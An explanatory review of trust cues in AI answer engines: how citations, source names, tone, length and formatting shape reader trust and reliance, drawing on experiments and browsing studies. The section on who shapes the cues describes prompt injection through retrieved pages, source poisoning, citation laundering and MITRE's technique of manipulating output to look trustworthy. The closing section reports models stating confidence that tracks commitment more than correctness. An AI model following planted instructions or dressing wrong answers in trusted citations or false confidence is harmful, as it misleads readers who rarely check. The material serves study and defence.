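# How the trust cues in AI-generated answers are exploited

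## What trust cues are and how an AI answer comes to carry them

An answer engine is an AI system that searches for sources and writes one answer from them, usually with links to those sources. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can work this way, and so do Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above the ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports, from Google's own figures, that AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion people. Checking an answer against its sources takes time, so readers rely on what they can see at a glance, such as links or the familiar name of a website.

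An answer can have all of these cues and still be wrong. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview linked to the Hall's own website, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees, but according to the overview there was no record of his induction. The New York Times reported the case in April 2026, in a story that The Star also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Nothing in the story suggests that anyone had tampered with the page or the system.

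The link in that answer was a trust cue: a visible feature of an answer that readers take as a sign that it is reliable. The main kinds are these:

- Citations, meaning the numbered markers or links that tie a sentence to a source.
- Source names. A reader who sees a government domain beside a sentence about passports may go no further.
- Tone. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on how people read a model's written explanations, varied this by swapping words: "might" and "possibly" for a hedged version, "definitely" and "without doubt" for a confident one.
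- Length and detail, including exact dates and figures.
- Formatting: headings, bullet points, tables, orderly paragraphs. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) notes that readers can mistake fluency and familiar structure for grounds to believe something, even where the interface is plain.
- Interface elements such as badges, site icons and link cards. Google, for instance, has begun to put a "Subscribed" label on links to publications the user pays for, as Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced.

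Citations are an awkward member of this list because they do two jobs. A link makes an answer cheaper to check, and it also makes the answer look more authoritative to someone who never checks. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, treats these as separate functions. The difference matters because citations can raise trust even when the support behind them is weak, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier experiments. (Trust here is an attitude. Reliance, which is acting on an answer or adopting it, is a behaviour, and the two can come apart.)

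### When a cue carries information

Using cues can still be reasonable. A cue is informative as long as reliable answers show it more often than unreliable ones do, and the larger that gap is, the more informative the cue.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of a system's answers are reliable, and citations appear in 90% of the reliable answers and 30% of the unreliable ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are reliable and 720 of those carry citations. Of the 200 unreliable answers, 60 carry them. So there are 780 cited answers, and the chance that any one of them is reliable is

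$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{cited}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{720}{780} \approx 92\%.$$

Only 80 of 220 answers without citations (36%) are reliable, so a reader can learn a good deal about an answer's reliability by checking whether it has citations.

Suppose unreliable answers also come to carry citations 90% of the time. The system is as accurate as before, but it now gives 900 cited answers, of which 720 (80%) are reliable. The reader could have assumed that same 80% without checking for citations. A reader who still treats a cited answer as 92% likely to be reliable will expect about 69 bad answers among those 900, but will meet 180. If more than 90% of unreliable answers carried citations, a citation would become a slight reason for suspicion.

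A reader cannot see this shift from a single answer. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), a study of AI-written health advice, makes a related point. It draws on Judith Donath's claim that a signal becomes unreliable when it is sometimes honest and sometimes dishonest. The study adds that people can allow for this only if they can tell where the signal has become dishonest, and its participants lacked that information.

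The presence of citations can't help readers tell a good AI Overview from a bad one, because essentially all overviews have them. Any evidence of quality that the citations provide has to come from the pages they link to.

### From question to cited answer

An answer engine is built around a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to shape how it answers people, including how sure it sounds and how much it writes. On its own, the model has no documents to consult. MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) reports Google's explanation that generative models predict a likely sequence of words and do not retrieve facts. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the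 system fetches documents first and the model writes its answer from them. Different parties control different steps.

The process begins with a search. The user controls the wording of the question, but the model may add other searches, which Google calls "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches about herbicides and removing weeds without chemicals. The provider controls the index and the ranking. Publishers control the content of their pages and, to some extent, whether those pages are eligible. Google requires a page to be in its index and eligible to appear with a text snippet, and the site must be included in the AI features.

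Next comes selection, which belongs almost entirely to the provider. In November 2026 Google published its own description of this stage, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reproduced the steps. Google's systems check the ranked results for relevance and hand snippets from them to the model. Outsiders can only infer the rest. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries from a single US location in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear in the first page of results for the same query. They read this as a sign of a separate selection mechanism. Query fan-out could produce much the same pattern, since a page that ranks well for a related search need not rank for the original one. Either way, a reader should not assume that a cited page is one of the top results for the question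 they typed. (The cited domains were, on average, more credible than the first-page results, so the separate pool is not obviously a worse one.)

The model then receives the question, the selected text and the developer's instructions as one long input and produces the answer piece by piece. The developer has the most influence over the answer, through post-training and those instructions. Whoever wrote the retrieved pages also has some influence, and not only by supplying facts. Because source text and instructions are part of the same input, someone can use a technique called prompt injection, which means putting a sentence in a web page that the model follows as if the user had typed it.

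Attaching citation markers is a separate matter from deciding what to claim. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), a study of attacks on citations, describes two designs. In the more common one, the model writes the marker as it writes any other word, and software then maps the marker to a source. In the other, the system adds citations after the draft is complete. Google's description resembles the second design, in that the model composes a response from the results it found "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information". Neither design requires the marker to name the page that the claim came from. Developers decide a lot at this step. OpenAI's guide *Citation Formatting* tells developers building on its models to specify the marker's syntax, when the model should cite, and what it should do when support is missing.

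The operator of the interface controls the last step, display. Software that uses OpenAI's web search receives each citation as a web address, a title and a position in the text, and OpenAI requires the software to show inline citations as prominent, clickable links. Settings can change what a link means. When a developer turns off inline citations in the service of xAI, the company behind the Grok models, the answer comes only with a list of what xAI describes as pages "encountered during search", without matching them to sentences. A reader could easily mistake that list for a bibliography. Google weighs the relevance and quality of links against a clear layout and a diverse set of sites, so the choice of which links to show is partly a design decision.

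### Existence, support and cause

It follows that a citation can fail in several places, and it helps to ask three things about it separately.

Models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to flag doubtful chatbot answers, lists this problem alongside misrepresentation of real sources. Invented sources are the easiest failure to catch, because a system that accepts only citation markers for pages it has fetched should rule out most of them.

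Citation support means that the linked source backs the claim. The Yo-Yo Ma answer plainly lacked it, since the linked page contradicted the text. The failure is usually less blatant. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview gave 1987, but the correct date is 11 May 1986. It linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

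How often the cited pages fail to support an AI answer depends heavily on whether one counts individual claims or whole answers. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found 11.0% unsupported by the cited pages. About 4.1% conflicted with the cited text, and for 7.0% the text did not address the claim, though some of these may reflect pages that the researchers' software could not fully read. Oumi, an AI startup that tested 4,326 searches for The New York Times, judged whole answers. In February 2026 it found 91% of them accurate, but 56% of the accurate ones linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% the previous October. Google objected that the benchmark contained errors, and Oumi checked the answers with AI, which can also make mistakes. The two results are closer than they look, because a low error rate per claim can produce a high one per answer.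 If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 56% of seven-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. This calculation is only an illustration, since the two tests used different questions.

A respectable source name is little help in judging whether a claim is faithful to that source. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sources and the fidelity of the claims were largely independent.

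Citation faithfulness, the hardest of the three to see, is whether the cited source caused the claim. A model may draw a claim from one page, or from its training data, and then cite a different page that happens to agree. That page supports the claim, but the citation is not faithful. This is fairly harmless when the claim is true, but when it is false, the citation can hide where the error came from. An attacker can also get a model to credit a false claim to a trusted source that does not support it, which Guo calls citation laundering. Reading the cited page cannot show whether it caused the claim. That requires testing the system, for example by removing a source and seeing whether the answer changes.

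A citation can pass all three tests and still mislead the reader when the source itself is false. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI errors, opens with an AI Overview that in February 2025 cited as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. The reader needed provenance, the verifiable record of where the information came from and who published it.

### Who shapes the cues

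Training can shape a cue with no attacker involved. If the people or programs that score answers during post-training give higher scores to answers that look careful, the model learns to produce careful-looking answers, including on questions it gets wrong. This is one way the 30% in the worked example could rise.

A company that runs an answer engine can add trust cues on purpose. It sets the tone in its instructions to the model, and it chooses the badges and the order of the links. It usually has legitimate reasons. OpenAI tells developers that reliable citations "build trust and help readers verify" answers, and Google reported that people in early tests were significantly more likely to click links labelled as their subscriptions. But a company that wanted to persuade readers could use the same controls, and readers have little way to tell the difference.

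Outsiders can plant false content where an AI system will retrieve it and use it as evidence, which is called source poisoning. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that the BBC journalist Thomas Germain did this with a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship, which ChatGPT and Google's systems soon repeated as fact. The FBI alleges that source poisoning was also used for money, in a $1.3 million romance scam described in Harrison Dupré's *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (2026). Source poisoning is worse for the reader than a change in appearance alone, because it both makes the answer false and supplies a citation for it.

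Outsiders can also use hidden instructions. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, has listed this technique since March 2025 as "LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation" (AML.T0067; LLM stands for large language model). MITRE defines it as using prompts to manipulate parts of a model's response "in order to make it appear trustworthy to the user". These parts include the wording, links, suggested follow-up actions, citations, and the descriptive data attached to retrieved documents. According to MITRE, the attacker's aim is to keep operating in the victim's systems without the users noticing. MITRE rates the technique's maturity as "Demonstrated" and that of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, as "Realized".

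MITRE lists three variants under citations: giving the wrong citation, making up a new one, and giving the right citation for data that the attacker supplied. Guo attributes a fourth variant, authority bias, to the catalogue, but it is not in MITRE's text. A reader can catch an invented citation by checking that the source exists, and can usually catch a wrong one by reading the source. Neither check catches a correct citation to an attacker's page, and testing what caused the claim would only confirm that the citation is accurate.

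## How readers respond to citations and source names

Readers can catch an invented or mismatched citation by opening the source, but most don't, so a citation affects them mainly by appearing beside the text. Two experiments published in 2025 found that citations make people say they trust an AI answer slightly more, with little sign that bad citations do this less well than good ones. In a third experiment from the same year, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with sources. This result conflicts with the other two less than it seems to, because the third experiment supplied good sources and recorded what people did, while the other two mainly recorded what people said.

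### Citations and stated trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see answers with zero, one or five citations. Software added the citations after ChatGPT had answered, either by running a web search on the answer and attaching the top results or, for some participants, by attaching links from other people's questions. Participants saw only bracketed numbers and had to hover over a number to see its web address.

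Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. A single citation accounted for most of the increase, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points. Random citations added 0.27 points less, but still about 0.13 points more than no citations.

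That 0.13 is weak evidence for the abstract's claim that trust rose even when the citations were random, and the paper reports no separate significance test for it. The tests also treat the 3,040 ratings as independent, although only about 300 people gave them, which makes all of the results look more certain than they are.

The penalty for random citations is doubtful too. Relevant and random citations looked alike unless people moved the mouse over a number, and people looked at the address for only about 10% of cited answers. If those looks produced the whole average gap of 0.27, each one would have had to lower the score by about 2.7 points. But random-citation answers that people did check still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Much of the gap is probably a chance difference between the two groups of people. The experiment mostly measured how readers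 respond to bracketed numbers, since that was all they saw of the citations in most answers.

Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked a citation tended to rate the answer lower. Doubt may have led them to check, since participants chose when to do so and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look. Ding and colleagues expected this, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means no longer monitoring them. Their analysis therefore uses trust to predict checking, not the reverse. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises earlier work as showing an effect in the other direction, with trust typically declining when readers verify references and find them inaccurate.

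Other evidence suggests that doubt often comes before checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people with lower trust in the system made more use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Ding and colleagues compared ratings on the questions before and after a check and found no significant change, even among people who had uncovered a random link. This counts against a lasting effect of checking. A check might still have lowered the rating of the checked answer, but an experimenter would have to choose at random who checks to find out.

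Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults. Participants all read answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, collected in January 2024, when the feature was still called Search Generative Experience. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. Trust was the average of five ratings on a seven-point scale (accurate, believable, unbiased, complete, trustworthy). Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with an interested friend.

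References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. These effects are small, about 1.5% and 2% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% for relevant citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Li and Aral also reshuffled people among the groups 500 times and found that chance alone produced effects this large 3.0% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing. The effects are therefore probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

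Li and Aral also tested versions of seven of the nine answers in which they replaced one link with a bad one. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust in these versions was 0.02 points lower, which is not a significant difference. They conclude that references induce trust even when "hallucinated, invalid or broken". This conclusion is broader than their test, which changed only one link per answer and left the others working. The result shows that readers overlook one bad link among several, but not how they would react if every link were bad. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page, but Li and Aral found no sign that the extra time helped them notice the bad links.

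In the experiment, Google's answer about fighting inflation accidentally included higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer even though the mistake was evident from the source's title.

The effect of references was larger for people without a college degree, people who worked outside technology, and Democrats (compared with Republicans). The paper's conclusion also lists people with less experience of generative AI, but its results show no significant difference by how often people used it. References significantly raised trust for only three of the nine queries, those on inflation, AI and jobs, and civilian oversight of the police. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources affected trust most for factual or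 technical questions, while readers largely ignored sources on subjective ones. Li and Aral's results don't fully fit this pattern, because references made no significant difference for the factual question of how often adults need vaccines.

Li and Aral gave another group answers with coloured highlighting. Orange marked claims that conflicted with evidence online, and some answers also had green on claims with valid references. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18, more than references had raised them. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points below answers with both colours. If the two versions were about equally common, nearly all of the loss came from the orange-only answers. Li and Aral say that highlighting reduces trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but the design doesn't fully support this because nobody saw green highlighting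 alone. The drop isn't necessarily bad, since readers had good reason to doubt the claims in orange.

### Sources and reliance on wrong answers

Unlike these two experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied whether the answer was right and asked people to commit to an answer of their own. Its 308 US participants each answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Half of the responses were wrong, half included three clickable sources, and half included a paragraph of explanation. Kim and colleagues measured reliance by whether the participant's final answer matched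 Theta's.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, by 10 percentage points without an explanation and about 6 with one. They increased acceptance of right answers by a smaller amount. Kim and colleagues did not find that increase significant by itself, but they did find a significant difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers. Explanations increased agreement with Theta on both right and wrong answers, but less so when they contradicted themselves. For example, the wrong answer about Brazil said yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.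 People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had an inconsistent explanation, compared with 83.3% of those that had a consistent one.

(Participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the questions were chosen to be misleadingly hard. The comparison between rows is more likely to carry over to other settings than the percentages themselves.)

### Why the experiments disagree

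Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment measured. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources made people more confident in their own final answers (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). People also thought Theta had justified its answer better (3.90 against 2.81). If Kim and colleagues had collected only these ratings, their results would have looked much like those of the other two experiments. But they also looked at which answers people chose, and found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

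People can also trust a system less without relying on it less. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that sets an answer's claims beside the evidence for them, 26 participants reported lower trust in the model, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's replies and logged how 77 people worked with it. Similarly, some of the people who relied on it most had hesitated and asked follow-up questions before accepting the false information. Trust and reliance are still related. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the system more also followed its advice more, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

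A second problem with an overall trust score is that it mixes right and wrong answers. Sources made people better at telling the two apart, but average agreement with Theta's bare answers was 72.7% without sources and 70.8% with them. An experimenter who saw only those averages would conclude that sources had almost no effect.

The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, though, because good citations can improve people's stated opinions too. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes experiments with a data analysis chatbot, in which citations led to the steps and results behind each claim. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. So the quality of the sources matters. The sources Kim and colleagues used were all real and relevant, and generally accurate, so someone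 who opened one after reading a wrong answer had a good chance of finding evidence against it, unlike someone who opened a random or broken link.

Readers also have to open the sources for their content to help. Participants in the Theta experiment clicked a source for 26% of the responses that had any. When Theta was wrong, they got 37.0% of questions right if they had clicked a source, 24.2% if they hadn't, and 19.5% if the response had no sources. Slightly more than half of the overall improvement therefore came from the quarter of cases in which participants clicked. Clicking may not explain all of that difference, since careful people may be more likely both to click and to answer correctly. Even participants who had opened a source went along with the wrong answer 63% of the time.

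All three explanations have some support. Together they suggest that citations make answers look better to readers in general but mainly protect those who open them. Opening a source helps only if the source contradicts the error. Source poisoning produces wrong answers backed up by the pages they cite, and none of these experiments systematically tested that combination. Readers who opened such a page would find the false claim confirmed, so checking might even make them more likely to believe it. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

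### How often readers open a source

Experiments probably overstate how often people check sources, because participants know researchers are studying how they handle the answers. Records of ordinary browsing give much lower figures. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center. They found that people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. People clicked ordinary search results on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. The study was observational, so it can't show that the Overviews caused this difference, but the difference remained after controlling for the length and form of the query.

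Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied browsing records from US desktop computers and found that a visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. These figures don't exactly measure how often people check sources, because many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search and so have nothing to check, and people also follow links to buy things or use a tool.

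| Study | Data from | What counted | How often | People who did it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Experiment, March 2024 | Holding the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues | Experiment, August 2024 | Clicking a source | 26% of responses with sources | 39% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Browsing, March 2025 | Clicking one of the first three cited sources | About 1% of visits | Not given |
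| Shi and colleagues | Browsing, October 2024 to July 2025 | Visiting an outside site from ChatGPT | 5.4% of sessions | 26% of households |

The browsing data are more than a year old, and both products have changed since. Still, the gap between 26% and 1% is so large that the full benefit in the Theta experiment is unlikely to carry over to everyday searches. If the part of the benefit that came from clicking shrank in proportion, almost none of that part would be left.

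Surveys suggest more checking than the browsing data do. Ryser and colleagues cite a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it, so about a third presumably did some checking. They also cite an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified AI content. These figures count people, while the browsing data count visits, and someone who checks occasionally can reasonably say that they check. A similar gap appeared in the study by Ding and colleagues, where 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, but over 90% of the cited answers went unchecked. The rate per answer is the one that matters to someone trying to spread a false answer, because a reader who checks only other answers won't catch it.

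People may mostly check the answers that matter most to them. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One reported trusting ChatGPT completely when it was fine to be wrong, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. If people behave as they say, the average rate of checking understates how well readers protect themselves on serious questions. Ding and colleagues found no type of question for which participants checked answers significantly more often, but those participants had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong.

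Low rates of checking are also partly due to design. Chapekis and colleagues point out that on a phone, an AI Overview may not show any sources until the user expands it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine AI systems and concluded that current designs often reduce them to "static decorations".

### Familiar names

None of the three main experiments tested whether a link to a government website reassures readers more than a link to an unknown blog, though it seems obvious that it should. Ding and colleagues hid the addresses behind numbers. Li and Aral varied whether a link was valid, but did not compare well-known publishers with obscure ones. Kim and colleagues let people see the addresses in the Theta experiment, including the CIA's World Factbook for the question about Brazil, but did not compare famous sources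 with unfamiliar ones either.

Direct studies are also scarce for AI advisers that carry the name of a known organisation, such as an airline's customer service chatbot or a hospital's assistant, according to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. The review suggests that a branded interface may make it harder for users to judge how far to trust an answer, but it calls the question "understudied" and gives no estimate of the effect. There is reason to expect an effect, because a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a booking is trying to get something done and can reasonably take the reply as the airline's own word. An organisation may also advertise its system as reliable or already vetted, which works against any warning it displays about mistakes. The review cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline tried to avoid blame for its chatbot's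 misleading information by treating the chatbot as a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The ruling doesn't show how much the airline's name added to the customer's reliance on the chatbot.

To measure how a source's name affects readers, an experimenter could put the same wrong answer under different names and record separately whether people doubted it, whether they tried to check it, whether the check succeeded and whether they acted on the answer. The review recommends measuring these steps separately because most existing studies measure only the last one. The closest comparison so far is by Li and Aral, who showed one group the AI Overview text as an ordinary Google result and told them that AI had not written it. Willingness to share rose by 0.14 points. Trust rose by only 0.04, and in the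 reshuffling test chance alone produced a difference that large 27% of the time. This tested the label "AI", and both versions looked like Google, so a trusted organisation's name could have a larger or smaller effect.

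## How readers respond to confident tone, length and formatting

Most readers never open a source, so they judge an answer largely by its text. Experiments show that readers respond strongly to how sure the wording sounds, and that longer explanations make them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It says it is 90% sure of 60 answers, but only 42 of those (70%) are right. It says it is 60% sure of the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The second group is perfectly calibrated and the first is overconfident by 20 points. The usual summary, called expected calibration error, averages these gaps and weights each group by its size:

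$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{60}{100} \times |0.70 - 0.90| + \frac{40}{100} \times |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.12$$

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless to readers. The chatbot got 66% of its answers right, so it could have reduced its calibration error to zero by saying "66% sure" every time, but readers still couldn't have told which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

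Most answers don't state the model's confidence as a percentage, so readers have to infer one from the wording. The model does assign a probability to each possible next word, and researchers can use these to work out the probability it assigns to its chosen answer.

### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal probabilities for their answers with readers' estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. The 301 US participants read questions with a model's explanation of its answer. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the lead author described "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

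The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 for both GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of that overestimate may differ in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that these now-old models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers also knew little about the subjects. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they did slightly worse than the model.

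In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words). They were least confident in bare statements of about nine words, which gave no reasons. But they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with long explanations (a discrimination score of 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57). The extra length couldn't have made the answers more accurate, because the researchers fixed each answer before asking the model to explain it. Longer explanations also contained more reasons and factual claims, so the experiment can't show whether readers responded to the length itself.

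The researchers also told the models to say they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers' confidence rose with each step, for all three models. But the instruction also changed the content of the answers. For example, the right answer to one question was that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 gave that answer but added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which makes no sense for carts that are stuck together. Some readers may have been reacting to bad reasons for doubt as well as to the words "not sure".

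Readers can make good use of tone when it is informative. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and found that both calibration and discrimination improved. They simulated this with ratings they had already collected, so no participant had used a system that worked this way.

### Hedges and reliance

An earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), recorded what people did as well as what they believed. In it, 404 US participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. The engine never hedged for one group. For two others, it hedged on half of the questions, using a first-person phrase ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") for one group and an impersonal phrase ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...")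 for the other.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the engine from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the engine got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges mostly undid the harm from an unreliable system. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

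| Group | Engine right, no hedge | Engine right, hedge | Engine wrong, no hedge | Engine wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine never hedged | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

(People without the engine got 77.9% of the first set of questions right and 64.7% of the second.)

Impersonal hedges seem to have made people more careful only with the answers that contained them. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, since people who saw them also did better when an unhedged answer was wrong and were less willing to use the system in future. This part of the analysis was exploratory and the margins of error are large, so the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of hedge is only suggestive.

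Other experiments have found much larger effects of wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) used a similar task with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Participants had almost nothing but the wording to go on, so the task probably overstates the effect of wording in a full answer.

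Rathi and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty on exam questions, and found that 11% of its strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 15% across five languages. They multiplied error rates by reliance rates to estimate how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong, and got about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. These estimates are rough, because the errors came from exam questions and the reliance from geography trivia. They also assume that people rely on strongly worded answers just as often when the answers are wrong. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this may not protect Japanese speakers much, because people were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English.

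A false answer can be convincing without emphatic wording if it simply leaves out hedges. Rathi and colleagues note that models' answers rarely include statements about confidence unless the user asks for them, and that people tend to rely on plain statements ("The answer is...") even more than on strongly worded ones.

Some expressions of doubt may increase trust. Rathi and colleagues cite a study that found higher trust at medium levels of uncertainty, and in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more when uncertainty was marked word by word. Confidence can also backfire. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises research on human speakers in which the confident ones were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. But speakers lose credibility only if someone notices the error, which is unlikely if readers don't check.

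### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

A model's stated confidence is often only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which weakens the case for relying on it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. The study later showed each model its answer again and had it choose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

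In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated ratings had discrimination scores of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for internal probabilities. Across all eight models, the ratings' score for predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer was on average 0.16 higher than their score for predicting whether the answer was correct.

That gap could also appear if the ratings were just noisy estimates of correctness, because a model that withheld every answer with a low rating would make choices its ratings predicted very well. To check, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the internal probabilities could account for. For verbal ratings in the four non-reasoning models, what remained still predicted whether the model withheld the answer (a median of 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). These ratings therefore seem to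 include something unrelated to correctness. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models because their internal probabilities were often worse than their stated ratings at identifying right answers, which made those probabilities a poor basis for the test. The ratings still have some value, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

Models also state more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers, presented as either the model's own or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence. A user who wants a second opinion can therefore paste the answer in as their own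 suggestion and ask how likely it is to be right. This reduced overconfidence in the study but didn't eliminate it.

Many confidence ratings are too uniform to help. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models tend to give scores near the top of the scale however well they perform. In one of Kumaran's tests, over 98% of one model's numerical ratings were 100 out of 100. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), hedges in ordinary prose don't reliably reflect the model's internal confidence.

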